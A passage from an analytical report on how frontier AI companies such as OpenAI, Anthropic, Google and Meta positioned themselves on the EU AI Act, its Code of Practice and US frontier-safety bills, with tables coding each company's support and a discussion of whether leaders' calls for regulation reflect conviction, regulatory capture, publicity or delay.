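On 24 May 2023, eight days after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman said in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act then under negotiation. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. In June *Time* published documents, released under freedom-of-information rules, showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to weaken the law. OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not itself high-risk, although it could be put to high-risk uses. It also opposed an amendment that could have treated systems generating human-like text and images as high-risk, and suggested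 that labelling the output would be enough.

This doesn't plainly contradict what Altman told the senators, since he also told them that current models didn't need a licence. The European text would have imposed duties on products that OpenAI was already selling, whereas the American licence, the stricter rule, would have applied only to more capable models that it hadn't built.

OpenAI largely got what it wanted on that point. The final Act does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default and gives them separate rules. Those rules were in doubt in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that the makers of such models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Companies including France's Mistral had lobbied for lighter treatment. The European Parliament rejected the proposal, and the binding rules stayed in the Act.

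Those rules have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and since August 2026 it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company earning $20 billion a year could face a fine of $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum for a violation of SB 53.

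### The Code of Practice

The Act is general, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice explaining how a developer can comply. The Commission published it in July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most powerful models. It requires a company to write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and go ahead only if the risk is below that level. The company must also normally bring in outside evaluators.

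Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must prove by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed, though Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, warned that the Act and the Code risked slowing Europe's development of AI. He also objected to departures from EU copyright law and to requirements that might expose trade secrets.

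xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that other parts of the Code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright chapter went too far. The chapter it accepted is the one about catastrophic risk, so xAI's partial signature is a larger commitment on safety than its silence on California's SB 53 that autumn would suggest.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. If the Code did go far beyond the Act, Meta lost little by refusing, because the Commission can enforce only the Act. But a year earlier Meta had signed the Seoul pledge, which no regulator would review. In it, Meta promised thresholds and a framework that have much in common with the Code's safety chapter.

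Signing the Code shows less about the other companies than it seems to, because the Act already bound them and signatories got clearer expectations and probably an easier relationship with the regulator. But signing can still oblige a company to do what its own framework no longer requires. The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework three months before the Commission published the Code.

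## How often did a call for binding rules lead to support for a specific bill?

Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have admitted that voluntary measures are not enough. How often their companies then supported a specific bill depends on how support is defined. For example, Anthropic told Governor Newsom in 2024 that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and different observers have since listed the company as a supporter, a cautious supporter or neutral.

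### The coding rule

A measure counts here if its main duties fall on frontier developers and concern catastrophic risk. Six of the measures described so far qualify: the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the federal FRONTIER Act. Export controls don't count because they bind chip and equipment makers. Nor do the four California bills that OpenAI endorsed in September 2026, which concern auditors, gene synthesis and children's chatbots.

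Each company gets one entry for each measure:

- Early: it said it supported the measure before the legislature's final vote.
- Late: it said so only after the measure had passed.
- Changes: it asked for changes, or backed only part of the measure, without supporting the whole.
- None: somebody looked for a position of the company's own and found none, or the company said it had none.
- Opposed: it opposed the text, including "oppose unless amended".
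- Unknown: there is no record either way.

A chief executive's public statement counts as the company's, but a trade group's does not. Calling a law "a step" in the right direction counts as support only if the company also says it supports the law, so Meta's praise of SB 53 in those terms after it passed does not count. For the RAISE Act, the June 2025 vote counts as the final one, although legislators didn't pass Hochul's rewritten text until 2026.

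| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Changes, 2022 | Unknown | Changes, Nov 2025 | Changes, 2022–23 | Changes, Sept 2025 | None, Nov 2025 |
| SB 1047 | Opposed, Aug 2024 | Changes, Aug 2024 | Opposed, June 2024 | Changes, June 2024 | None, 2024 | Early, Aug 2024 |
| SB 53 | Late, Sept 2026 | Early, Sept 2025 | None, Nov 2025 | None, Nov 2025 | Unknown | None, Nov 2025 |
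| RAISE Act | Late, Dec 2025 | Late, Dec 2025 | None, Nov 2025 | None, Nov 2025 | Unknown | None, Nov 2025 |
| SB 315 | Early, May 2026 | Early, May 2026 | None, July 2026 | None, July 2026 | Unknown | None, July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Changes, Sept 2026 | None, Nov 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| EU Code of Practice (not counted) | Signed, 2025 | Signed, 2025 | Signed, 2025 | Refused, 2025 | Signed, 2025 | Signed one chapter, 2025 |

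Each date is that of the company's own statement or lobbying or, if neither was available, of the outside source that recorded its position. The entries dated November 2025 come from the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, and those dated July 2026 come from the next edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The information on Microsoft's lobbying over the EU Act comes from *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong that draws on the tracker AI Lab Watch. Anthropic's position on the FRONTIER Act comes from Charlie Bullock's remark on 30 November that the company had supported only its own draft.

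The two entries for SB 315 are the least certain of the early ones. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* mentions endorsements by both companies in the week that the Illinois House passed the bill, but gives no dates. Broadband Breakfast reports that both companies took part in negotiating the bill, so early support is likely. OpenAI, at least, endorsed the bill before the governor signed it in July, which was unclear from Lehane's September post.

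### The counts

| | Early | Late | Changes | None | Opposed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| xAI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| All six | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 2 | 8 |

Excluding the eight unknowns leaves 28 entries, seven of which are support. The share that are support changes a lot depending on which entries are included.

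| Entries counted | Support |
|---|---|
| All known entries | 7 of 28 |
| The same, without late support | 4 of 28 |
| Transparency laws only (SB 53, RAISE, SB 315) | 6 of 15 |
| Laws that can block a model or assign liability (EU AI Act, SB 1047, FRONTIER Act) | 1 of 13 |
| Companies whose leaders made an admission (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft) | 6 of 13 |
| The other three companies | 1 of 15 |

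The RAISE Act is among the transparency laws because the support went to the rewritten version, without the ban on releasing dangerous models.

The three companies whose leaders admitted the limits of their voluntary commitments supported far more laws than the other three, but support depended even more on the type of law. OpenAI and Anthropic supported all three transparency laws, while Microsoft's position on them is unknown. The three companies have seven known positions on laws that can block a model or assign liability, and none is supportive. Their leaders had asked for licences, mandatory testing before release, or a government power to block models, but the laws the companies supported contain none of these.

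In its August 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic stopped short of saying that it supported the bill. This entry matters more than any other here because, if the letter counted as support, that record would be one in seven, and Anthropic would have supported four of the five measures on which its position is known.

Signing the EU Code doesn't count as support because the AI Act already bound the companies. If a full signature counted as late support, the total would rise to 11 of 34, and Google and Microsoft would each have one entry of support.

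### Did support rise with time?

Support rose from one entry in 11 on the two oldest measures to six in 17 on the four later ones, but the bills also changed over that period. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators had shifted their attention from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. The rise in support may therefore be due as much to legislators moving closer to the companies' positions as to companies becoming more willing to accept regulation.

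Comparing only laws of the same kind gives a better test. OpenAI supported SB 53 and RAISE late and SB 315 early. On laws with more force, it went from opposing SB 1047 to backing the audit clause of the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI's position did change, in a way that fits the reasons Lehane gave in September. Anthropic shows no such trend, having supported SB 53 early in 2025 and SB 315 early in 2026. Google, Meta and xAI took no public position of their own on any of the three transparency laws.

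### Is it stronger for transparency than for power to block?

This is the clearest pattern in the count, though all the support for transparency laws came from two companies. The only support for a stronger law was Elon Musk's post on X about SB 1047.

Companies can more easily support a law that requires little of them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could comply with SB 53 by writing that it did "essentially nothing" about the risks because it considered them unimportant. New York's original bill, by contrast, required protections to be reasonable, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic endorsed that version. The publication Transformer wrote that the endorsements of SB 315 suggested the companies didn't expect compliance to be onerous, although it also thought the audits made this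 law meaningfully stronger than its predecessors.

Saxena reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley in Congress, named disclosure, transparency and third-party audits as the measures that both large developers and safety advocates support. He didn't mention licences or a power to block.

### Does it come late in a bill's life?

Three of the seven entries of support came after the final vote. Two of those are from OpenAI and Anthropic, which welcomed the rewritten RAISE Act in December 2025, before legislators had voted on the new text. Both would count as early if the rewrite were treated as a separate bill, so the split between early and late support is a weak test.

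In most of the entries, support came once the text was nearly settled. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after legislators weakened it, and Musk backed SB 1047 days before the final votes. The main exception is OpenAI's early support for the FRONTIER Act, which covered only the bill's audit clause.

A company has a defensible reason to wait before endorsing a bill, because the bill may change substantially after it is introduced. But a company that waits takes no risk for the bill when its sponsors most need help.

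### Do they prefer federal law in principle to any federal bill?

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have all said they prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. Anthropic said so even when it endorsed SB 53. None of them has publicly endorsed in full any frontier safety bill from a member of Congress.

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists two other bills from the same month as the FRONTIER Act that developers could have supported. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a framework for testing models before deployment and for voluntary incident reporting. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. There is no record of a developer's position on either bill.

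Timing may partly explain why there are few federal endorsements. If companies usually wait to endorse a bill until its text is nearly final, and no federal frontier safety bill has reached a floor vote, we would expect few endorsements so far. Anthropic's draft law fits this explanation less well, because the company was willing to commit to legislative text early when it had written the text itself.

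### What outside scorecards found

The Future of Life Institute's scorecard is the most systematic comparison. For the 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators, including "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations". Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas.

The experts didn't grade the policy indicator separately but as one of ten in the area called Information Sharing, where Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. Google got the same grade as OpenAI, although OpenAI supported three of the six measures in the count and Google supported none. The grades presumably match because the area also covers matters such as publishing system prompts and reporting incidents, so they are a poor measure of support for legislation.

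The institute's written findings are closer to the counts. It concluded that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. It advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments. It didn't give Anthropic that advice, but it had finished collecting evidence four months before Anthropic's draft bill leaked.

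The institute isn't a neutral judge of these laws because it campaigns on AI risk and one of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53.

Several of its entries are also out of date or wrong. In July 2026 the institute still listed "N/A" for OpenAI and Anthropic on the RAISE Act, although both had welcomed it seven months earlier and Jack Clark of Anthropic had publicly criticized it before that. The institute recorded that OpenAI opposed SB 1047 because requirements such as third-party evaluation would hinder innovation, but Kwon argued mainly in the letter that a state shouldn't be the one to impose them. When the institute introduced the indicator, as *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025), it already recorded the positions of industry groups tied to Google, and it later recorded that Meta opposed RAISE "through" its trade groups. Under the stricter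 rule used in this report, those entries are "none".

The LessWrong post uses much the same evidence but is harsher, concluding that all the American frontier developers oppose strong regulation "to varying degrees". It relies on public information and gives one person's short judgements rather than grades. It classes OpenAI as an opponent of SB 53, while the Future of Life Institute found no public stance. Both mention the company's August 2025 letter to Newsom, but the institute filed it under preemption. OpenAI's entry in this report is "late" only because Lehane claimed in 2026 that the company had supported the law, so a reader who doubts his claim has reason to change it.

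The post classes Anthropic as neutral on SB 1047 and warns against reading its letter as support, since someone who thinks a bill is only slightly better than nothing may reasonably prefer a veto and a better bill the next year. The institute called the same letter "cautious support". The appendix of *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), an academic comparison of EU, Chinese and American rules, lists both Anthropic and OpenAI as supporters of the bill. This is wrong about OpenAI's final position, since the company wrote to the bill's author to oppose it.

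A company's silence on a bill is just as open to interpretation. Project Liberty (2025) described most industry executives as neutral on SB 53 because they didn't publicly oppose it. But trade groups that represent Google and Meta opposed SB 53 unless legislators changed it, and also opposed RAISE and SB 315. If a trade group's position counted as that of its members, both companies would count as opposing all three transparency laws, and the number of entries recording opposition would rise from two to at least eight.

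Academic researchers have mostly studied how companies influence officials, rather than how often a call for binding rules led to support for a specific bill. A company can do the first without ever taking a position on a bill. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines how public comments bring evidence to regulators, and cites a 2024 study of regulatory capture in AI governance by Kevin Wei and colleagues.

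### What the counts miss

A company's public position may differ from what its lobbyists ask for. The LessWrong post gives its author's impression that the companies are "even more anti-regulation in private than in public", which is an informed guess. Anthropic's draft law is a documented case of such a difference. Before the draft leaked, a count like this one would have shown only that Anthropic had taken no position on the FRONTIER Act. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino said that Anthropic had shared the draft with "a small number" of offices already working on the subject, and that it left out some of what Anthropic would ultimately like.

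The counts also don't show whether a company came to accept a bill as written or had it changed first. Rebecca Kern, a reporter at The Capitol Forum, said that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois bills before they passed, and that a federal law modelled on them would therefore meet less resistance, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Illinois law includes annual independent audits, so the companies' involvement didn't make it purely nominal. But without the drafts they exchanged with legislators, outsiders can't tell whether the companies argued for the audits, accepted them, or got them weakened.

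Finally, these findings rest on few cases. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53's full duties apply to only about five to eight companies, so the six companies here are most of the industry rather than a sample. The 28 entries are not all independent evidence, however, because OpenAI and Anthropic account for six of the seven entries of support, and four of Microsoft's six entries are unknown. If both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the whole FRONTIER Act, support for laws with blocking power or liability among companies that admitted limits to their voluntary commitments would rise from none of seven entries to two of seven.

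## Do the admissions reflect conviction, self-interest or both?

Observers have offered four explanations for why the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for stronger rules than those in the laws their companies endorsed. The leaders may believe AI is dangerous but think they can't stop developing it unless others do too (conviction). They may want rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't (regulatory capture). They may be advertising how powerful their products are (publicity). Or they may be calling for regulation in general to delay a particular law (delay). One person can have all four motives, and outsiders can't observe any of them, but each would lead a company to behave somewhat differently.

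### Conviction

Altman wrote his 2015 posts before OpenAI existed, and Amodei dates his work on AI risk to 2016, long before Anthropic. Alberto calls Amodei "mostly honest" partly because Amodei wanted safety regulation before he had any power to bring it about. Such early warnings are good evidence of what a person believed at the time, but weaker evidence of how a chief executive with investors now weighs that belief against his other goals.

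Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is genuinely concerned, but not that Altman or Musk is. He argues that Amodei's concern still "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

A company's leaders could be sincere and still not stop on their own if they thought competitors would carry on. In September, Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leader who meant this would still bear some costs that competitors don't, and would keep asking for rules that bind his own company even when officials opposed such rules.

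### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. People now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in that article. ProMarket (2021) explains that influencing regulators takes lobbying, campaign money and the promise of later jobs for officials. A few producers with a lot at stake can organise to provide these, while millions of consumers with a little at stake each usually can't.

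Frontier AI has a handful of producers with a great deal at stake. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds other reasons to expect capture in the sector. The technology changes fast, and officials who know less than the companies turn to them for expertise. It also points out that these companies have their own interests.

According to ProMarket, Stigler's phrase "as a rule" is too strong. A law can protect the public and help large companies at the same time. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of the economist Sam Peltzman's examples. Established drug companies can more easily bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe than small innovators can, and America's 2010 banking reforms were meant to make banks safer but led many smaller ones to close. So evidence that a safety law would benefit Anthropic isn't evidence that the law is bad, or that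 Anthropic wants it for that reason.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a company can profit from a cost it also pays, if the cost hurts its rivals more and the company can then raise its prices or take their customers. If an audit regime cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million.

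David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, made this argument against Amodei's November plan. VandeHei and Allen report that he called its requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun made a similar charge while he was at Meta, which gives its models away.

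The companies' main reply is that the rules would exempt small developers. Amodei wrote in November that the regulation Anthropic has supported "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies", in a passage quoted by Hot Air, a conservative site hostile to him. With a revenue threshold of $500 million, the company earning $100 million in the example would pay nothing, and audits would cost the smallest covered company 4% of its revenue. The law would then give startups a cost advantage over Anthropic, but it might still protect the largest developers from a rival that had just passed the threshold.

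Hot Air objects that Anthropic's computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations is only about a hundredth of what today's frontier models use. But Anthropic's June proposal also included a revenue or spending test, so a startup would not be covered just for crossing the computing threshold. VandeHei and Allen point out that small models can be dangerous too, particularly ones that users can download and modify. The exemption for smaller developers that answers Sacks therefore weakens the law as a safety measure.

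Townhall has a better test of motive, which is whether a company supports product liability as well as audits. Audits cost roughly the same whatever a product does, while liability grows with the harm it causes, so a large company seeking protection from rivals would prefer audits. Townhall noted that Amodei's September essay didn't mention product liability. In November, though, he asked Congress to leave liability intact even for companies that comply with a safety law. A company trying only to exclude smaller rivals would have no reason to ask for this, since it would benefit from a legal shield.

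*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but still finds this kind of regulatory capture unlikely. It observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that would keep competitors out, though large ones have often turned existing rules to their advantage.

### What experts told Wei and colleagues

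*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the most detailed study of how AI companies influence American policy. They define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. The definition covers weak rules, or none at all, as well as rules that shut out competitors. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

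Most of the interviewees worried that industry would get weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were skeptical. One thought developers weren't seeking barriers to entry because they hadn't yet built successful businesses around their products. Another thought such barriers made little difference when a single training run costs billions of dollars. The first reason is much weaker now, since Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row in 2026, according to Karpf.

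A former congressional staffer suggested a subtler motive. A large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. This motive fits Anthropic's support for SB 53 quite well.

Interviewees most often said companies exert influence through agenda-setting (15 of 17 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13) and influence over academic research (10). Some gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments as examples of agenda-setting. Wei and colleagues add that voluntary measures can be beneficial and most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

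The sample is small, and the interviews took place before any of the state laws passed. The interviews show what informed people suspected, not what the companies intended. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, including those by LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen, because the accusers stand to gain from them.

### Accelerationists who reject the premise

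Sacks has accused Amodei of exaggeration since at least May 2025, when he said on the *All-In* podcast that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries but that Amodei was hyping them beyond the evidence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which takes Sacks's side, traces the dispute from that appearance. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he compared a proposed regulator to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that approvals would take years and China would win.

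When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Sacks told him and Altman to "go ahead". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He also thought that liability for a damaging cyberattack and customers' dislike of unpredictable models already gave them a commercial reason to do so. If they slowed down alone, he wrote, they would earn goodwill, and if they didn't, it would show that their call for a slowdown was a bid for regulatory capture. Both companies did slow some of their work that autumn. Sacks still called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, though by then Amodei was also asking for a law.

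His other objection is about the abuse of power. After the Democrats' victory in November, he predicted that a federal department would have to approve frontier models and would use that power to suppress opinions, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Andreessen says officials told him during the Biden years that AI would belong to two or three large companies under government control, and that he shouldn't fund startups, according to PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026). This is one side's account of private meetings.

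Size thresholds don't address the worry that the government will abuse its power. Amodei argues that its blocking power should cover only a few catastrophic risks and follow a defined administrative process. The existing situation is not obviously safer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and the company had to block everyone because it couldn't check its users' citizenship. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic says it was given about 90 minutes' warning and no specific reasons, and that Sacks argued the administration's case the next day. Administrations already have some power over models that they could misuse, and a statute with a fixed procedure might limit it.

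### Publicity

A warning that a product could end civilisation also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. In September 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what the companies had to gain from such warnings. Experts and former government evaluators said the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk distracts from current problems such as the military use of AI. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's pointed to its recent pause in training.

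Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air. It had warned investors in its draft prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. That warning is poor evidence of the company's motives. Companies selling shares in America must disclose serious risks, and investors can sue over what a prospectus leaves out, so a company would include much the same warning whether or not it believed it.

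The listing can't explain the warnings Amodei gave the Senate in 2023, but it may explain why he and others repeated them so loudly in 2026. Publicity also explains general warnings better than it does detailed proposals. A company can make its product sound impressive without proposing a liability rule or a 60-day waiting period, and an investor who took the waiting period seriously would expect Anthropic to grow more slowly.

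The listing may matter more for what Anthropic does next. Common Dreams reports that the company has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which it can't cancel. It must therefore pay roughly $41 billion a year even if its own researchers recommend a pause. Those contracts would make it harder for even a sincere chief executive to stop.

### Delay, and who sets the terms

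A company can also head off a law by doing part of what the law would require. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in 2000. Suppose a law would be worth 8 to the public, and campaigners would have to spend 3 to get it passed. They would gain 5, so they campaign. If the industry voluntarily provides protection worth 5.5, the law would add only 2.5. That is less than the cost of the campaign, so they give up. The public is then better off than with the law, at 5.5 instead of 5, because nobody had to pay for a campaign. Maxwell and his co-authors found that such self-regulation can benefit everyone. They also found that American companies cut their toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members.

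In the example, the result depends on the industry keeping protection at 5.5 after the campaign ends. If the industry later cuts it to 2, the public loses 3.5 and has to campaign again. Anthropic's withdrawal of its unilateral pledge in February 2026 is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

Lina Khan and the AI Now Institute argue that technology companies have used self-regulation this way before. Khan writes that Meta began overseeing itself around 2018, apparently to head off government scrutiny, and that jury trials later revealed it had concealed evidence of harm to children. In 2019, when activists wanted to ban police use of facial recognition, several companies began saying they supported regulation. Microsoft backed a law in Washington state that made audits optional and included no ban, according to Brennan and colleagues of the AI Now Institute. The New Republic's *Anthropic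 CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* compares Amodei with oil companies that endorsed a global climate agreement and a carbon tax with no practical chance of happening, while lobbying against the laws then under consideration. It grants that the oil companies' promises weren't all for show.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) find the same pattern in how companies describe the science of testing models. In 2023 OpenAI called methods for evaluating risk "nascent" and wanted governments to help them mature. In 2024 Amodei gave the "nascency" of the field as a reason to avoid overly prescriptive laws. Yew and Judge argue that such descriptions can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls, whether or not the tests work. But the science was immature in 2024, and a company that only wanted delay would have kept saying so. Amodei told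 Newsom that stricter rules might make sense in two or three years, and he asked for them in 2026.

Some of these critics would object to the companies' influence even if every leader were sincere. Karpf says Amodei wants the government to require what Anthropic already does, and he warns, citing history, against letting an industry write its own rules. He thinks embedded evaluators will either earn far less than the company staff they sit beside and eventually apply for jobs at the company, or earn comparable salaries from the same funders. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, welcomes the appeal to slow down but suspects it may be an effort to pre-empt government regulation.

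The American Conservative reports that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It adds that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. These ties are a good reason for somebody other than the company to choose and pay the evaluator, though they don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and METR has published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. In November Amodei accepted part of this argument by proposing that evaluators come from the government or from private organisations it licenses, whereas Anthropic's draft bill in October would have let evaluators certify themselves.

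The companies' best defence against the charge of delay is Anthropic's record in the states, where it opposed the ten-year ban on state laws and endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote. OpenAI's defence is weaker. When asked in September about the company's motives, spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". In October, Altman told Politico he favoured a "lighter touch regulatory stance" and that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). He may have meant ordinary harms rather than catastrophes, but OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules a month earlier.

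### Safety advocates who want more

Other critics think the danger is at least as great as Amodei says. thezvi supports much of the November plan, including its positions on preemption and liability, but thinks the tests and audits may be ineffective. He disagrees more deeply with Amodei's belief that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He considers even the "top" in Anthropic's "race to the top" to be "woefully inadequate".

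Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed 60 to 90 days would let progress accelerate dramatically and bring the industry dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, Common Dreams reports. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models one at a time because nobody knows how to reliably predict what a model might later do. They warn that companies could then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Senator Bernie Sanders said that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator.

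Amodei still rejects a halt. He would presumably reply to Yoon that his plan lets the agency lengthen the wait. He hasn't answered Westover and Sheffield, whose objection is harder because the power to block models in his plan depends on assessments that can recognise a dangerous one.

Only Charlie Bullock draws a conclusion about motive. He thinks Anthropic's lobbying is consistent with a company that wants to race towards recursive self-improvement "with as little oversight from democratically accountable bodies as possible". Anthropic's Anthony Cimino defended the October draft in a reply that thezvi quoted. He said that some of the company's ideas, such as those on pacing, were too new to put into legal language, and that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that didn't limit regulation at the state or federal level. On this account, Anthropic needed to accept preemption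 to get a law.

### Testing the explanations against the record

The table compares eight pieces of evidence with the four explanations. "Capture" here means only seeking rules that keep smaller rivals out, because companies seeking weak rules would act much like companies seeking delay. The ratings are judgements, and some are close calls.

| Evidence | Conviction | Capture | Publicity | Delay |
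|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Amodei worry about AI before they run frontier developers | Fits | Neutral | Fits poorly | Fits poorly |
| Altman asks the Senate for a licence, May 2023 | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| OpenAI opposes SB 1047 in 2024 and asks for no rules on models in May 2025 | Fits poorly | Fits poorly | Neutral | Fits |
| Anthropic opposes the ban on state laws, June 2025 | Fits | Neutral | Neutral | Fits poorly |
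| Anthropic endorses SB 53, September 2025 | Fits | Fits in part | Fits | Fits in part |
| Both companies pause or delay some work, 2026 | Fits | Neutral | Fits | Fits |
| Anthropic circulates its draft bill, autumn 2026 | Fits poorly | Fits poorly | Neutral | Fits |
| Amodei asks Congress to leave liability intact, November 2026 | Fits | Fits poorly | Neutral | Neutral |

Altman's request for licensing is the most famous of these admissions and the least informative. He would have made the same request whether he was worried or wanted to exclude competitors, impress investors or seem cooperative while no bill was close to passing. OpenAI's later conduct is more informative. If the company had wanted licensing to keep rivals out, it would have had no reason to drop the idea in 2025, when it was larger and had more rivals to fear. A wish to delay regulation explains its conduct up to 2025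 better than a wish to use regulation against rivals.

The pauses are nearly as ambiguous, because self-interest could explain them too and announcing them made the companies look responsible. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence of conviction, because the company could have avoided it. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and that a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction on 26 March. The dispute concerned issues such as the use of AI in autonomous weapons and intelligence work, so it is evidence that Anthropic will accept losses for some principles, but it doesn't directly show that the company would do so for its views on catastrophic risk. The dispute also fits poorly with the idea that Anthropic hoped to capture the federal government.

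A developer's support for a rule that restricts it more than its rivals would be even stronger evidence of conviction, but the record contains almost no examples. The state laws put the same duties on every large developer, and Anthropic already did most of what SB 53 requires. The closest example is Amodei's waiting period, but he hasn't settled which models it would cover. If it covers models significantly more capable than anything else in the industry, it mostly restrains the leader and lets competitors catch up. If it covers models significantly more capable than the company's own previous one, it restrains every developer about equally. Anthropic, which Karpf says is currently winning, would give up much more under the first version.

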